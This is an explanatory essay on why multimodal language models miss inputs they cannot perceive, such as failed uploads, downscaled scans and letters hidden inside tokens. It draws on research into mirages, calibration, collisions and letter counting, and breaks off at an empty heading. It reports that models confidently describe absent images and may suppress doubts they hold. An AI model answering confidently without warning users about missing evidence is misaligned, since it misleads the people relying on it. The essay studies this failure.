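# Why Models Fail to Notice Inputs They Cannot Perceive

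## Four ways an input can be out of a model's reach

The leading language models now accept pictures, sound or documents as well as text. Each type of input is called a modality. In every modality, the model works only from what its input path delivers. The input path is the chain of devices, software and conversion steps between the world and the model's computation. A perceptual gap is a feature of the world that a system's answer depends on but that its input path does not deliver in usable form. Models often answer with full confidence despite such gaps and don't warn the user.

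Letter counting is a familiar case. A model asked how many r's are in "strawberry" may give the wrong number. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) treats this as the canonical example of a trivial task that language models get wrong. The seven older models tested, of which GPT-4o was the strongest, averaged 77% on questions of this form.

In the other case, a user types "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and attaches the file, but the upload fails and the model receives only the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent leading models of late 2025 questions like this without an image, and on average the models confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. Such an answer is a mirage, meaning one that treats an absent, blank or unrelated image as if it were the evidence.

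The model received every letter of "strawberry", in a sense, but none of the X-ray's pixels, though the two errors look much the same to the user.

### The path from the world to an answer

An X-ray starts as a pattern of radiation on a detector. Hospital software saves the pattern as a file, someone uploads the file, and ordinary software at the service hosting the model determines what reaches the model. The model has no part in these steps.

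The next stage is the encoder, which turns raw input, such as pixels, into the vectors (lists of numbers) that the rest of the model works on. In the usual design, as described in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), the encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. A lightweight adapter then converts those vectors into the language model's format. Papers often call the converted vectors image tokens. In Qwen3-VL, an open model that much of this research uses, one image token covers a cell of 32 × 32 pixels, according to *CueClash* (2026), a study of how such models judge three-dimensional scenes.

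Text goes through a tokenizer instead, a program that splits it into tokens (usually words or parts of words) and replaces each with an ID number. A common method is byte-pair encoding. Sato and Sasano explain in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) that it starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a training text, so common words tend to end up as one or two tokens. The model looks up a vector for each ID, called the token's embedding, and from then on processes text and images together.

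The language model passes all these vectors through a series of processing steps called layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states at the last layer determine the probabilities used to choose the tokens of the answer. To learn what a hidden state contains, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict one property from it, such as the angle of a line.

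### The four gaps

Information can drop out of reach in four ways along this path:

1. Missing input: the evidence never arrived.
2. Destroyed detail: something arrived, but an earlier step had thrown away the part that matters.
3. Undecoded detail: the information arrived intact, in a form that the model has to learn to decode.
4. Unused detail: the hidden states contain the information, but the answer does not draw on it.

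Input can go missing even when nothing breaks. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) lists privacy rules and the cost of acquiring data among the causes, along with sensor failure and transmission errors. Routine file handling can also leave input out. OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide for developers, explains that the company's interface extracts only the text from a Word or PowerPoint file, so the charts inside never reach the model. If the user converts the same document to PDF, the interface sends images of the pages along with the text. For spreadsheets, it parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a generated summary, so a model asked about row 4,000 has not received that row.

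Users cannot always tell from the screen whether a model can process an input. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, a recording can attach and preview successfully even when the selected model cannot transcribe it.

Destroyed detail is harder to notice because the model still receives a plausible input. In an example from the documentation of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an A4 page scanned at 1075 × 1520 pixels exceeds the limit on visual tokens, so the system shrinks it to 924 × 1307 before the model processes it. The smaller image has about 26% fewer pixels. Large print remains legible, but a decimal point or a footnote marker may be lost. Many different large images could produce the same small one, so no amount of computation on the small image can determine which was the original. Video also loses information in time. Asadi and colleagues used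 video benchmarks with at most 50 frames per clip. At that limit, evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video are about twelve seconds apart, and an event that begins and ends between two frames does not appear in the input.

With letters the situation is quite different, although people often explain the strawberry error by saying that the model "can't see" letters. Tokenization is normally reversible. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) calls a tokenizer exact when decoding always undoes encoding, that is, when

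decode(encode(x)) = x for every text x.

OpenAI describes byte-pair encoding as "reversible and lossless" in the notes to its tokenizer software, so two different texts can never share one token sequence.

The exceptions come mostly from clean-up steps around the tokenizer. *TokEval* (2026) names three sources of loss: standardizing Unicode characters, replacing unknown symbols with a catch-all token, and mishandling spaces. *Morpheus* (2026), a study of Turkish tokenizers, encoded and decoded 14 deliberately awkward lines of text with several tokenizer designs. Byte-level byte-pair encoding restored all 14, while WordPiece, an older scheme, restored 3. Some of the other tokenizers turned a superscript 2 into a plain 2, which erases the difference between x² and x2, but ordinary English words don't lose letters this way.

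So the r's in "strawberry" are all there for anyone who holds the tokenizer's vocabulary list. The model doesn't hold it. It receives an ID number, which is an arbitrary position in that list, and it has to pick up the spelling from indirect cues in its training text. Models manage this to a surprising degree. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes on the token embeddings of four models and found that the first letter was fairly easy to read off in three of them, and later letters progressively less so. Yet Llama 3 8B, one of the four, could spell out 94% of the tokens in full, because its later layers rebuilt what the embedding did not plainly show. Spelling is therefore something the model computes, with some chance of error, and counting letters adds further steps on top. (Uzan and Pinter found only a weak link between counting errors and the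 way the tokenizer had cut up the word.)

"Cannot perceive" literally applies only to missing input and destroyed detail. In those cases, the model can answer correctly only by guessing or by using clues elsewhere in the input, and training cannot bring the evidence back. When the detail is undecoded or unused, the model lacks a skill that developers can train.

Unused detail slightly stretches the definition of a perceptual gap, because the input path preserves the detail and the failure comes later. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) gives a clear example, using a task that asks which dot a line segment points to. A probe on the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-32B recovered the line's angle to within about 2 degrees, and a similar readout placed the right dot to within 0.71 of a dot. The model's own answers were off by 4 to 6 dots.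 The encoder had passed on accurate information, which the language model apparently corrupted.

A signal can be present in a model without affecting its answer. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B match abstract shapes across two images. The model answered 41% of the questions correctly, while a probe at the position where the model forms its answer got 64%. Removing or amplifying the component that the probe was reading changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the answers barely depended on it. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) corrupted similar signals in a model that was reading diagrams, and found that its answers did depend on them for some features. A probe's success alone therefore can't show whether the model uses the signal.

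### Error signals

A model can notice these gaps only if something inside it differs when they occur. An error signal is any internal quantity that differs when a gap affects the answer, and that could therefore trigger a warning. A model may have such a signal without anything acting on it.

When an image upload fails, the prompt contains no image tokens, and a model could use their absence to detect the problem. Some models evidently can, but inconsistently. When *OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the images from its questions, Gemma 4 declined to answer 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting. Javadov and colleagues use the term "silent sufficiency failure" for a closely related lapse, in which a model declares its evidence sufficient and then changes its answer after receiving the missing input.

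The shrunken scan is a worse case. If "1.5" loses its decimal point in the resize and looks exactly like "15", the model receives the same input as it would from a page that really said 15, so nothing inside the model can differ between the two cases. Often the damage leaves visible blur, which gives the model something to detect. But *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that models try to answer when the evidence is present but degraded, though they decline fairly readily when a page is missing or the question itself is flawed. A forceful instruction to abstain raised the models' score on unanswerable questions from 1% to 41%, which the paper interprets as a sign that models suppress doubts they already have. That may be right, but such an instruction could also just make a model decline more often on all questions, including answerable ones.

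Models notice problems in a question's wording more easily than problems with visual evidence. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a typical model was about four times as good at catching an impossible question ("the weight of a color") as at recognizing that the visual evidence could not support an answer. The error in an impossible question can be found in the text itself.

### Ignorance and invented detail

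Two other kinds of failure resemble perceptual gaps, and one is ordinary ignorance. If a user asks where an obscure organist was born, the model receives the whole question but lacks a fact that its training did not supply. This kind of failure can leave an error signal, because the unfamiliar name is part of the input. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found internal features separating known from unknown names, and that changed how often the model made things up by altering those features. When a decimal point is lost from the input, there is no unfamiliar name to produce such a signal. Even for names, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model may use a dedicated circuit to answer questions about its knowledge without inspecting its internal state.

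The other is hallucinated detail about an image that did arrive. Asadi and colleagues say a hallucination adds false details to a real situation, whereas a mirage gets the situation itself wrong, since there was no image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) is a good test of hallucination. Its 452 edited images each lack an essential part of some object, and the question is whether that part is visible. Human annotators got 97.6% right. Nine models that did well on the unedited originals often reported the missing part as plainly visible, and all nine failed on 73 of the images.

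People's success proves that the evidence was in the picture, but it may not have survived the encoder. Some of these hallucinations may therefore really be cases of destroyed or unused detail, which we could identify only by examining the model's internals.

### Noticing one damaged input and knowing a general limit

Detecting that a particular scan is too blurred to read is a separate ability from knowing that small print in general causes trouble. Detecting a damaged input requires an error signal in that input, but knowing a general limit does not. For example, a model that has learned that it miscounts letters can spell every word out first, or run a line of code, without detecting anything odd about "strawberry". General knowledge could therefore cover some of the cases where the single input offers no clue.

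Current models have little knowledge of their own visual weaknesses. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 27 open and 6 proprietary models to predict their accuracy on various kinds of visual task before attempting any. When tasks were compared in pairs, the open models' predictions identified the harder one 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Predictions based on the other models' average accuracy were right 94% of the time, so the relative difficulty of the tasks was predictable. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall accuracy almost exactly (86%, against an actual 87%), but it predicted its lowest accuracy on searching high-resolution images, which was one of its best tasks. On counting, 22 of the 27 open models predicted about the same accuracy with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three, and every open model underestimated how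 much its accuracy would drop.

Results are somewhat better outside vision. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that language models were overconfident throughout, but mostly better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Its questions were about individual tasks rather than kinds of task, so this result is not directly comparable with the one for vision.

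Kim and Moon did find a useful signal once the models began answering questions. They had each model answer five questions of the same type, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probability it assigned to its answers. This average was better than the model's earlier predictions at tracking weaknesses that other models did not share (a correlation of 0.26 against 0.12). The correlation is still modest, and it applies to types of task, not individual images. A model that is less confident on average about blurred receipts may still be confident about one whose decimal point is no longer visible.

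## Why a lost input produces no error signal

If a scan loses a decimal point, a prescription for 1.5 mg can reach the model looking exactly like one for 15 mg. This is a collision, in which the input path turns two different inputs into the same internal representation. Asking the model whether it is sure won't help distinguish them, and neither will using a better model.

### The collision argument

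Let x be the first page, x′ the second, and f everything the input path does to a page before the model processes it.

1. The pages collide, so f(x) = f(x′).
2. The user asks the same question about both, and the model computes its answer from the question and f(x) alone.
3. A confidence score, a probe or a request to double-check is also a computation on f(x). Call it g.
4. The same computation on the same input gives the same result, so g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)).

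A warning based on g therefore goes off for both pages or for neither. If the model picks its words partly at random, two runs can differ, but the probabilities are the same for both pages. This holds however sophisticated g is, including for monitors that nobody has invented yet.

The collision has to involve the whole input. If the prescription also gives a weekly total of 10.5 mg and that line survives the resize, the two pages no longer look the same to the model. The collision also has to matter for the task. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (Huang, 2026) counts a representation as adequate for a task when all the inputs that share it have a best answer in common. For example, two photos of a cat that differ by a speck of sensor noise can collide harmlessly if the task is to name the animal. Most of what an encoder discards is probably harmless in this way.

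Often the loss is only partial, and "1.5" and "15" arrive as slightly different smudges. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, covers these cases too. If an encoder computes Z from an input X, and a monitor computes C from Z alone, then

I(X; C) ≤ I(X; Z),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In plain words, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A sharpening filter may make a smudged digit easier to read, and a larger language model may get more out of the same vectors, but neither can recover more than the encoder passed on. A model could still guess the dose well because it knows what doctors usually prescribe. That is knowledge about prescriptions in general and not about this page.

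Text is different because the language model itself hardly ever causes collisions. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in the standard type of language model, two different token sequences almost surely produce different final hidden states. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when training starts from random parameters, and that ordinary training does not create them, though deliberately rounding the numbers inside the model could in principle. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states by trying candidate tokens one position at a time.

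When a text model overlooks something in its tokens, the information is still there, unused or not yet decoded. Different inputs can only become identical in earlier steps, such as the clean-up of unusual characters before tokenization. The proof doesn't cover image encoders or the resizing before them.

### Calibrated, and always wrong on the rare case

Confidence scores may not reveal a lost input, even in a calibrated model, because calibration describes accuracy averaged over many answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct nine times out of ten.

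Suppose 1,000 prescriptions reach the model looking like "15 mg", but only 900 said 15 and the other 100 said 1.5. The model does best by answering "15" every time with 90% confidence. It is then perfectly calibrated, because 900 of its answers are right, yet it gets all 100 of the 1.5 mg prescriptions wrong. If it instead answered "1.5" at random 10% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 82%. A stricter confidence threshold doesn't help either, because all 1,000 answers have the same score, and blocking the 100 errors would also block the 900 correct answers.

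Huang gives the general cost of such a collision when there are two possible answers. If a share m of all inputs falls into it, and p is the proportion of those that need one of the answers, the unavoidable error rate is

m × min(p, 1 − p).

If these prescriptions make up 5% of everything the model reads, the collision causes errors on 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of inputs. The error rate is highest when the answers are split evenly, but that case is also the easiest to catch, because a calibrated model would have 50% confidence and a threshold could stop the answer. When one answer is much more common than the other, the collision causes fewer errors on average, but the model's confidence is high enough to pass the threshold.

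The model's 90% confidence also depends on the mix of cases it learned from. On a children's ward where half of these prescriptions are for 1.5, the model would still report 90% but be right only half the time, and nothing in the scans would show that the mix had changed.

Huang shows that a model sometimes can't work out, even in general, that its representation is inadequate. Suppose the colliding inputs need different answers in one possible world, while the same answer suits both in another. If the two worlds are equally likely and the model's record of what it observed and did looks the same in both, any internal test of which world it is in will be wrong half the time. In Huang's example, the records match because they leave out whether the answers turned out to be right. When the records differ somewhat, the lowest possible error is (1 − TV)/2, where TV (total variation distance) runs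 from 0 for identical records to 1 for records that never overlap. Huang acknowledges that the mathematics is classical.

### Perceptual aliasing: when outcomes reveal the gap

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One internal state of the program can represent several different states of the world, a collision that Whitehead and Ballard (1991) called perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*.

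The worked example is a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 6 and a goal at the far end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 5,000, and each extra step away from it reduces a position's value by 20%. Position 5 therefore has a value of 4,000 and position 2 only 2,048. The program's sensors can't tell these two positions apart, so it learns a single value for both, somewhere in between. At position 3, the program learns to turn back because position 2, just behind it, looks the same as position 5, which is next to the goal. It then reaches position 5 less often, so the shared value drops and it goes forward again, never settling on a route.

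Moving forward is the right choice at both positions, so this collision wouldn't harm a program that had already learned the route, but it still ruins the learning.

Rewards carry information that the current observation lacks, and Whitehead and Ballard used them to find merged states. Their program took several views of each scene and acted on the most promising one. If the result was worse than predicted, the program reset that view's value to zero. The value of a merged state is sooner or later too high, while the values of accurate states eventually stop being too high. The method requires a world without chance events and at least one unambiguous view of every situation.

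In a world with chance events, low rewards may just be bad luck. McCallum's *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State* points out that the variance of the rewards therefore can't identify a merged state, in which the agent treats different situations as one. McCallum's test groups later rewards by where the agent came from. If the agent does reliably better after arriving from one place than from another (the confidence intervals don't overlap), its current observation leaves out something that matters, and the algorithm splits the state in two. *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2013) gives an example of why the past helps. A program has to pick up a green block and is looking at a red one. It can't tell from that view alone whether the red block is in the way. If it has just looked up from the green block, it can infer that the red one is on top and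 has to be moved.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent test, which predicts reward in two ways and uses the disagreement between the predictions as an error signal. In its example maze, the agent sees a blue or red square at the start, walks down a corridor of identical squares, and must turn up or down at the end depending on the first colour. If blue means up, an agent that has no memory and turns up two times out of three succeeds after 2/3 of blue starts and 1/3 of red ones. One method averages actual results, so it finds these rates. The other predicts step by step and treats each observation as complete, so it loses the colour in the corridor and predicts success half the time from either start.

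Allen and colleagues proved that the two predictions always agree when the observations are complete, and that if any behaviour of the agent makes them disagree, almost every behaviour will. But the test misses some gaps. In their Parity Check task, the agent sees two colours in a row, and the correct turn depends on whether they match. Each colour on its own is equally likely to lead to success or failure, so both methods predict the same average however the agent behaves. Giving the agent a single bit of memory, even one set by a random rule, nearly always made the predictions disagree.

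All these tests need rewards from many attempts. They can detect that a program's observations are insufficient, but they can't identify which case the program is facing on the first attempt. A deployed chatbot often gets no reward, because nobody tells it whether the dose was right.

### Why training need not correct the fault

During training, the model does get the correct answers, but with a true collision it can still learn only the 90/10 mix. A missing image is much easier to handle because the model could in principle learn to notice it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training does not teach it to.

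The first concerns the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For each example, the usual loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, measured in bits. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images:

loss without the image − best loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

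H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. A model that ignores images therefore loses only the information they add about the answer beyond what the question provides.

Take yes/no questions that the image settles completely, so that the best loss is zero. If the question gives no hint, ignoring the image costs 1 bit. If the text alone predicts the answer 90% of the time, the cost is

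−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and at 99% it is about 0.08 bits. A model that never looks at the images would then be within a tenth of a bit of perfect.

A model that uses the image still achieves a lower loss, by half a bit per question, so this doesn't prove that models will ignore their images. Ahmed and colleagues argue that they can still end up doing so because the language part starts out extensively trained, so it immediately predicts well from the text and leaves little error for the vision part to learn from.

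Images improve accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. In one paper, five commercial models answered 4,751 questions with and without the accompanying images. The images raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents, but by only 1 on a set of difficult medical questions (from about 41% to 43%). The small gain could mean that the medical images were unnecessary or that the models couldn't interpret them. The paper states that accuracy gains do not measure I(A; V | Q).

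As I read the mathematics, the second proposition is more important because it applies even to a model that uses every image perfectly. Readers can check the mathematics directly from the loss.

The loss is an average over the training examples, which always include the correct image, so what the model does without an image doesn't affect the loss. If the image were missing, one model might decline to answer and another might invent a fracture, yet both could have the same training loss.

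What fills the gap is a separate matter, and here Ahmed and colleagues make an assumption. Suppose, they write, that the model averages over the images that its training data makes likely for the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv.

Here p̂(v | q) is the model's implicit estimate of which images go with the question. If one kind of image dominates, the model answers roughly as if it had received that image. For example, people mostly ask about fractures when there is one to see, so the likely X-ray shows a fracture and the model describes it. This would fit Asadi and colleagues' report that mirages tend towards alarming findings. But by the ordinary rules of probability, the average on the right is also what a good guess based only on the text would be. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the model fills in something like an image or simply continues the text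 in the most likely way.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that training leaves this behaviour open. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on valid images only, the share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage rose from 45% to 96%. Part of the rise may come from style, since the training answers were very short and left little room to express doubt. Instructing the original model to answer directly was enough to raise its rate to 90%.

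### What the argument leaves open

The collision argument applies only to a monitor whose sole information is f(x). A model that also has information about the encoder, such as how much the service shrinks a page, can infer that small decimal points may be lost and treat every small "15" as doubtful. But it would have the same doubt about the 900 correct prescriptions as about the 100 misread ones.

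To tell them apart, the model needs new information, such as a close-up of the dose, the pharmacy's own record, or a correction from someone who knows the answer. Huang calculates the value of such a check, assuming that the representation is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate and that a reliable fallback exists. If the internal record offers no clue about which is true, and using the wrong method costs r on each of T occasions, a perfect check is worth up to Tr/2. For 1,000 prescriptions at $10 per mistake, that is $5,000.

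Feedback helps only if it differs between the cases. Huang notes that learning the penalty for the answers it gave may not be enough for a system, because it also has to estimate the penalty for the answers it didn't give.

A model can in principle detect that an image is missing or blank. A prompt without image tokens differs from one with them, and an all-black picture differs from an X-ray, so f(x) and f(x′) are not equal and the argument doesn't apply. When Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong images to the training, with a refusal as the correct answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on blank images fell from 74% to 0.4%. The original model's failure to flag those images was therefore learned.

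## Letters hidden inside tokens

The experiments suggest that models miscount the r's in "strawberry" mostly because they have trouble counting, and only partly because the tokenizer hides the letters, which is the explanation people usually give.

### How a word becomes numbers

Byte-pair encoding hides the spelling of a word. Suppose it learns from just six words: berry, ferry, merry, her, her, dry. The letters a to z have the IDs 1 to 26, and each step merges the most frequent pair into a new token with the next free ID.

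| Merge | Occurrences | New ID | The sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| e + r | 5 | 27 | b·er·r·y, f·er·r·y, m·er·r·y, h·er, h·er, d·r·y |
| r + y | 4 | 28 | b·er·ry, f·er·ry, m·er·ry, h·er, h·er, d·ry |
| er + ry | 3 | 29 | b·erry, f·erry, m·erry, h·er, h·er, d·ry |

To encode a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. "Cherry" becomes c, h, erry, so the model receives 3, 8, 29. The letter r is number 18, which isn't in that sequence, and nothing about the number 29 shows that its token contains two r's.

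Real tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and never merge across a space, as *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains. They also go on merging for much longer, and GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens, according to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025). The same paper shows that developers accept the loss of visible spelling because each prediction takes a lot of computation, and working in tokens requires fewer predictions. A model that writes "The capital of Spain is Madrid" makes 6 predictions in tokens and 25 in letters.

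A tokenizer can encode the same word in several ways, depending on its capitalization and the characters around it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into str, aw and berry, but uses a different first token if a full stop comes directly before the word, and quite different tokens if the word is in capitals. "Apple" has 11 separate entries in the vocabulary, and a model has to learn the spelling of each one.

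### How models learn to spell

This variety makes spelling slower to learn, but it also provides clues. According to Uzan and Pinter, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) attribute much of what models know about spelling to the different ways tokenizers split related words. If a typo or a capital letter makes the tokenizer split a familiar word in a new place, the new pieces appear in the same contexts as the old ones, and a model can learn that their spellings overlap. Training text also contains words that people have spelled out letter by letter.

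Hiraoka and Inui found that token embeddings reveal little beyond the first letter, and also traced where the rest of the spelling comes from. They had four models spell single tokens letter by letter after seeing a few worked examples. Every model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and the fifth more than 70%. Probes on successive layers showed that the next letter became harder to read partway through the network and then suddenly much easier. In Llama 3 8B, this sudden improvement came slightly before the halfway point. The neurons that contributed most to the first letter were mainly in the middle layers, while those for later letters were mostly near the end.

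In each case the probe read the hidden state just before the model wrote the next letter. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work out a spelling as it writes, but not that the complete spelling is available at once, which a model needs if it has to reply with a single number.

Models can also learn to count characters when their training text gives them a reason to. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines with a fixed maximum width, and predicting where such a line will break requires an estimate of how full it is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this:

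1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. It estimates the maximum width from the earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to work out how many characters remain.
4. It breaks the line if the word it is about to write is longer than that.

The team rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability. To check that the model used the character count, they replaced the part of the hidden state that encodes it with the average for a different count. This changed the model's prediction of whether the line would break.

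The model's character count is approximate. Probes on an early layer had a typical error of about 5 characters, and the model combines several signals to estimate the space left more precisely. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small model trained only to predict line breaks. Its internal character count emerged suddenly, just as its predictions became accurate. Hardly any ordinary text depends on how many r's a word contains, so tracking that number helps a model much less in training.

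### Spelling or counting?

A model that gives the wrong number of r's in a word may not have worked out the spelling, or it may have worked it out and then counted badly. Uzan and Pinter built the CharBench benchmark to find out whether tokenization causes such errors. They took 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large collection of text and asked seven models how often a letter occurs, how many different letters there are, and where a given letter first and last appears. The models had to reply with only a number. Their average accuracy was 50.3% overall and only 32% on the last position of a letter.

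For each question, the researchers then checked which properties of the word were correlated with wrong answers. When the models counted a letter, correctness had an average correlation of −0.31 with the number of times the letter occurred and −0.21 with word length, but only −0.05 with the number of tokens. The models mostly undercounted.

This is the pattern to expect from a process that can slip at each step. If a model misses each occurrence independently with probability γ, it counts all N of them correctly with probability

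(1 − γ)^N.

With γ = 2%, this gives 94% for three occurrences and 67% for twenty. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) applies this kind of argument to models that count whole items scattered through a passage. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' accuracy dropped sharply at large counts, even in short passages.

Still, the weak correlation with the number of tokens doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause. Every word in CharBench reached the models as tokens, so the comparison can't show how they would have done with plain letters. The results on position questions suggest a problem with spelling. GPT-4o made more mistakes on these questions when the token containing the letter was longer, and that length was the best predictor of its errors.

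In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute much more of the problem to the tokenizer. They tested over 30 models on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. People averaged 89% and the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 66%. They interpret the low scores on tasks about the insides of words as support for "tokenizer blindness", the hypothesis that models fail because tokens don't give them direct access to letters.

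But the models also failed at tasks that hardly depend on letters. When asked to rearrange a list so that no item stayed next to an old neighbour, o3 succeeded 32% of the time and most models almost never did. GPT-4o scored 41% on counting the parts of words (letters in English, components of characters in Chinese) and 45% on counting how often a whole word or character occurred in a text. It failed nearly as often with whole words, so tokenizer blindness can't be the main reason it miscounts.

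The difference is clearer in the stronger models. o3 got 96% on whole words and 75% on parts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99% and 78%. The two tasks use different texts, so the comparison is rough, but even these models, which could count reliably, scored about 21 points lower on parts. Some of that gap is probably due to hidden spelling.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) also argue that tokens matter. They asked eight open models for the lengths of English words and of random strings with the same lengths. The tokenizers split the random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for the English words. Across all their tasks, when performance on the two differed by a statistically significant amount, the models nearly always did better on the random strings. Unfamiliarity would have made the random strings harder, so the shorter pieces are a plausible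 explanation.

Their other main result is harder to interpret. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 98% for single-token words to 46% for words of six or more tokens. Single-token words were the easiest even though one number stands for all their letters. The models may have memorized the lengths of common tokens and then made mistakes when adding them. Words with more tokens are also longer, and the comparison did not correct for that.

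Evidence from inside the models points more strongly towards counting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models of 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Most of the models did little better than guessing, and the smaller Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1 whatever the word. Yet in most layers, a probe recovered the correct count from the word's last token more than 80% of the time, including for questions the model got wrong. In the last layers, the models moved probability away from the correct number and towards their usual answer.

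A probe trained on correct counts may do some of the adding itself, so the models had not necessarily finished counting. But the probes succeeded on words absent from their training data, which means the hidden states contained a good deal of information about the letters.

Similar failures occur in tasks that don't involve spelling. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models how many times a word was repeated in a list. Probes recovered the right count almost perfectly, but a component near the end of the network overwrote it with a fixed wrong answer. Disabling the component changed that answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers a different explanation: the model stores the count in a form that has almost no influence on which digit it outputs. Retraining only the weights for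 those digits raised accuracy to between 61% and 100% on four tasks when the model had to pick a digit, but did not improve free-text answers. The two explanations may apply to different models or prompts, but in both the model represents the count internally and fails to report it.

### Giving models the letters

The most direct test is to give a model each letter as a separate token and measure how many errors disappear. This doesn't require retraining because a tokenizer's vocabulary includes single letters as well as longer pieces. "Cat" is normally encoded as one token, but the three tokens c, a, t encode the same text. Researchers call any encoding other than the tokenizer's usual one a non-canonical tokenization.

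When Zheng and colleagues split words into single letters for Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, eliminating about a fifth of its errors. Hidden spelling could account for more of the errors than this, because the model had never been trained on text split this way, and that alone might cause some mistakes.

Conde and colleagues instead left the letters hidden and trained the model to count them. GPT-4o initially miscounted the r's in 1,188 of 7,790 English words, or 15.25%. After fine-tuning (additional training on a small set of examples) with other words and their r counts, it miscounted only 57.

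The researchers suggest that the model had learned how many r's each token contains. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model's error rate for the letter m also fell, from 11.8% to 1.6%, though the training covered only r. Presumably the model already had most of the spelling knowledge, and fine-tuning taught it to use it. For some reason, the error rate for the letter a barely fell, from 13.0% to 12.6%.

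Rabe and colleagues built spelling into the model from the start by combining each token's embedding with vectors for its first 16 bytes, marked with their positions. They trained models with and without this change on the same data. The change helped learning in general about as much as 8% more computing would have. In their largest model, which had fewer than a billion parameters, it raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version could spell a single word backwards.

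These results suggest that hidden spelling causes a minority of letter-counting errors, perhaps a fifth to a third in models like Llama 3.1 8B. The rest come from mistakes in adding up the letters or in turning the total into an answer. Hidden spelling probably causes a larger share of errors on questions about a letter's position. These proportions are rough estimates and will differ between models.

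A more radical solution is to drop the tokenizer and have the model read bytes or characters. Rabe and colleagues report that character-level models can match or beat token-based ones given the same data, but need far more computing because the same text becomes a much longer sequence. Some newer designs save computing by learning to group the bytes inside the model. Rabe and colleagues think these may eventually replace tokenizers, but consider them risky for large training runs because they are so complex. Larni and colleagues note that the byte-level model ByT5 and the character-level model CANINE were more robust on character tasks, though few deployed systems use such designs. Reading bytes makes English spelling visible, since each letter is one byte, but the model still has to learn to count. It doesn't show the model the components of a Chinese character, because the bytes are only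 a code number for the whole character.

### The same text in unusual pieces

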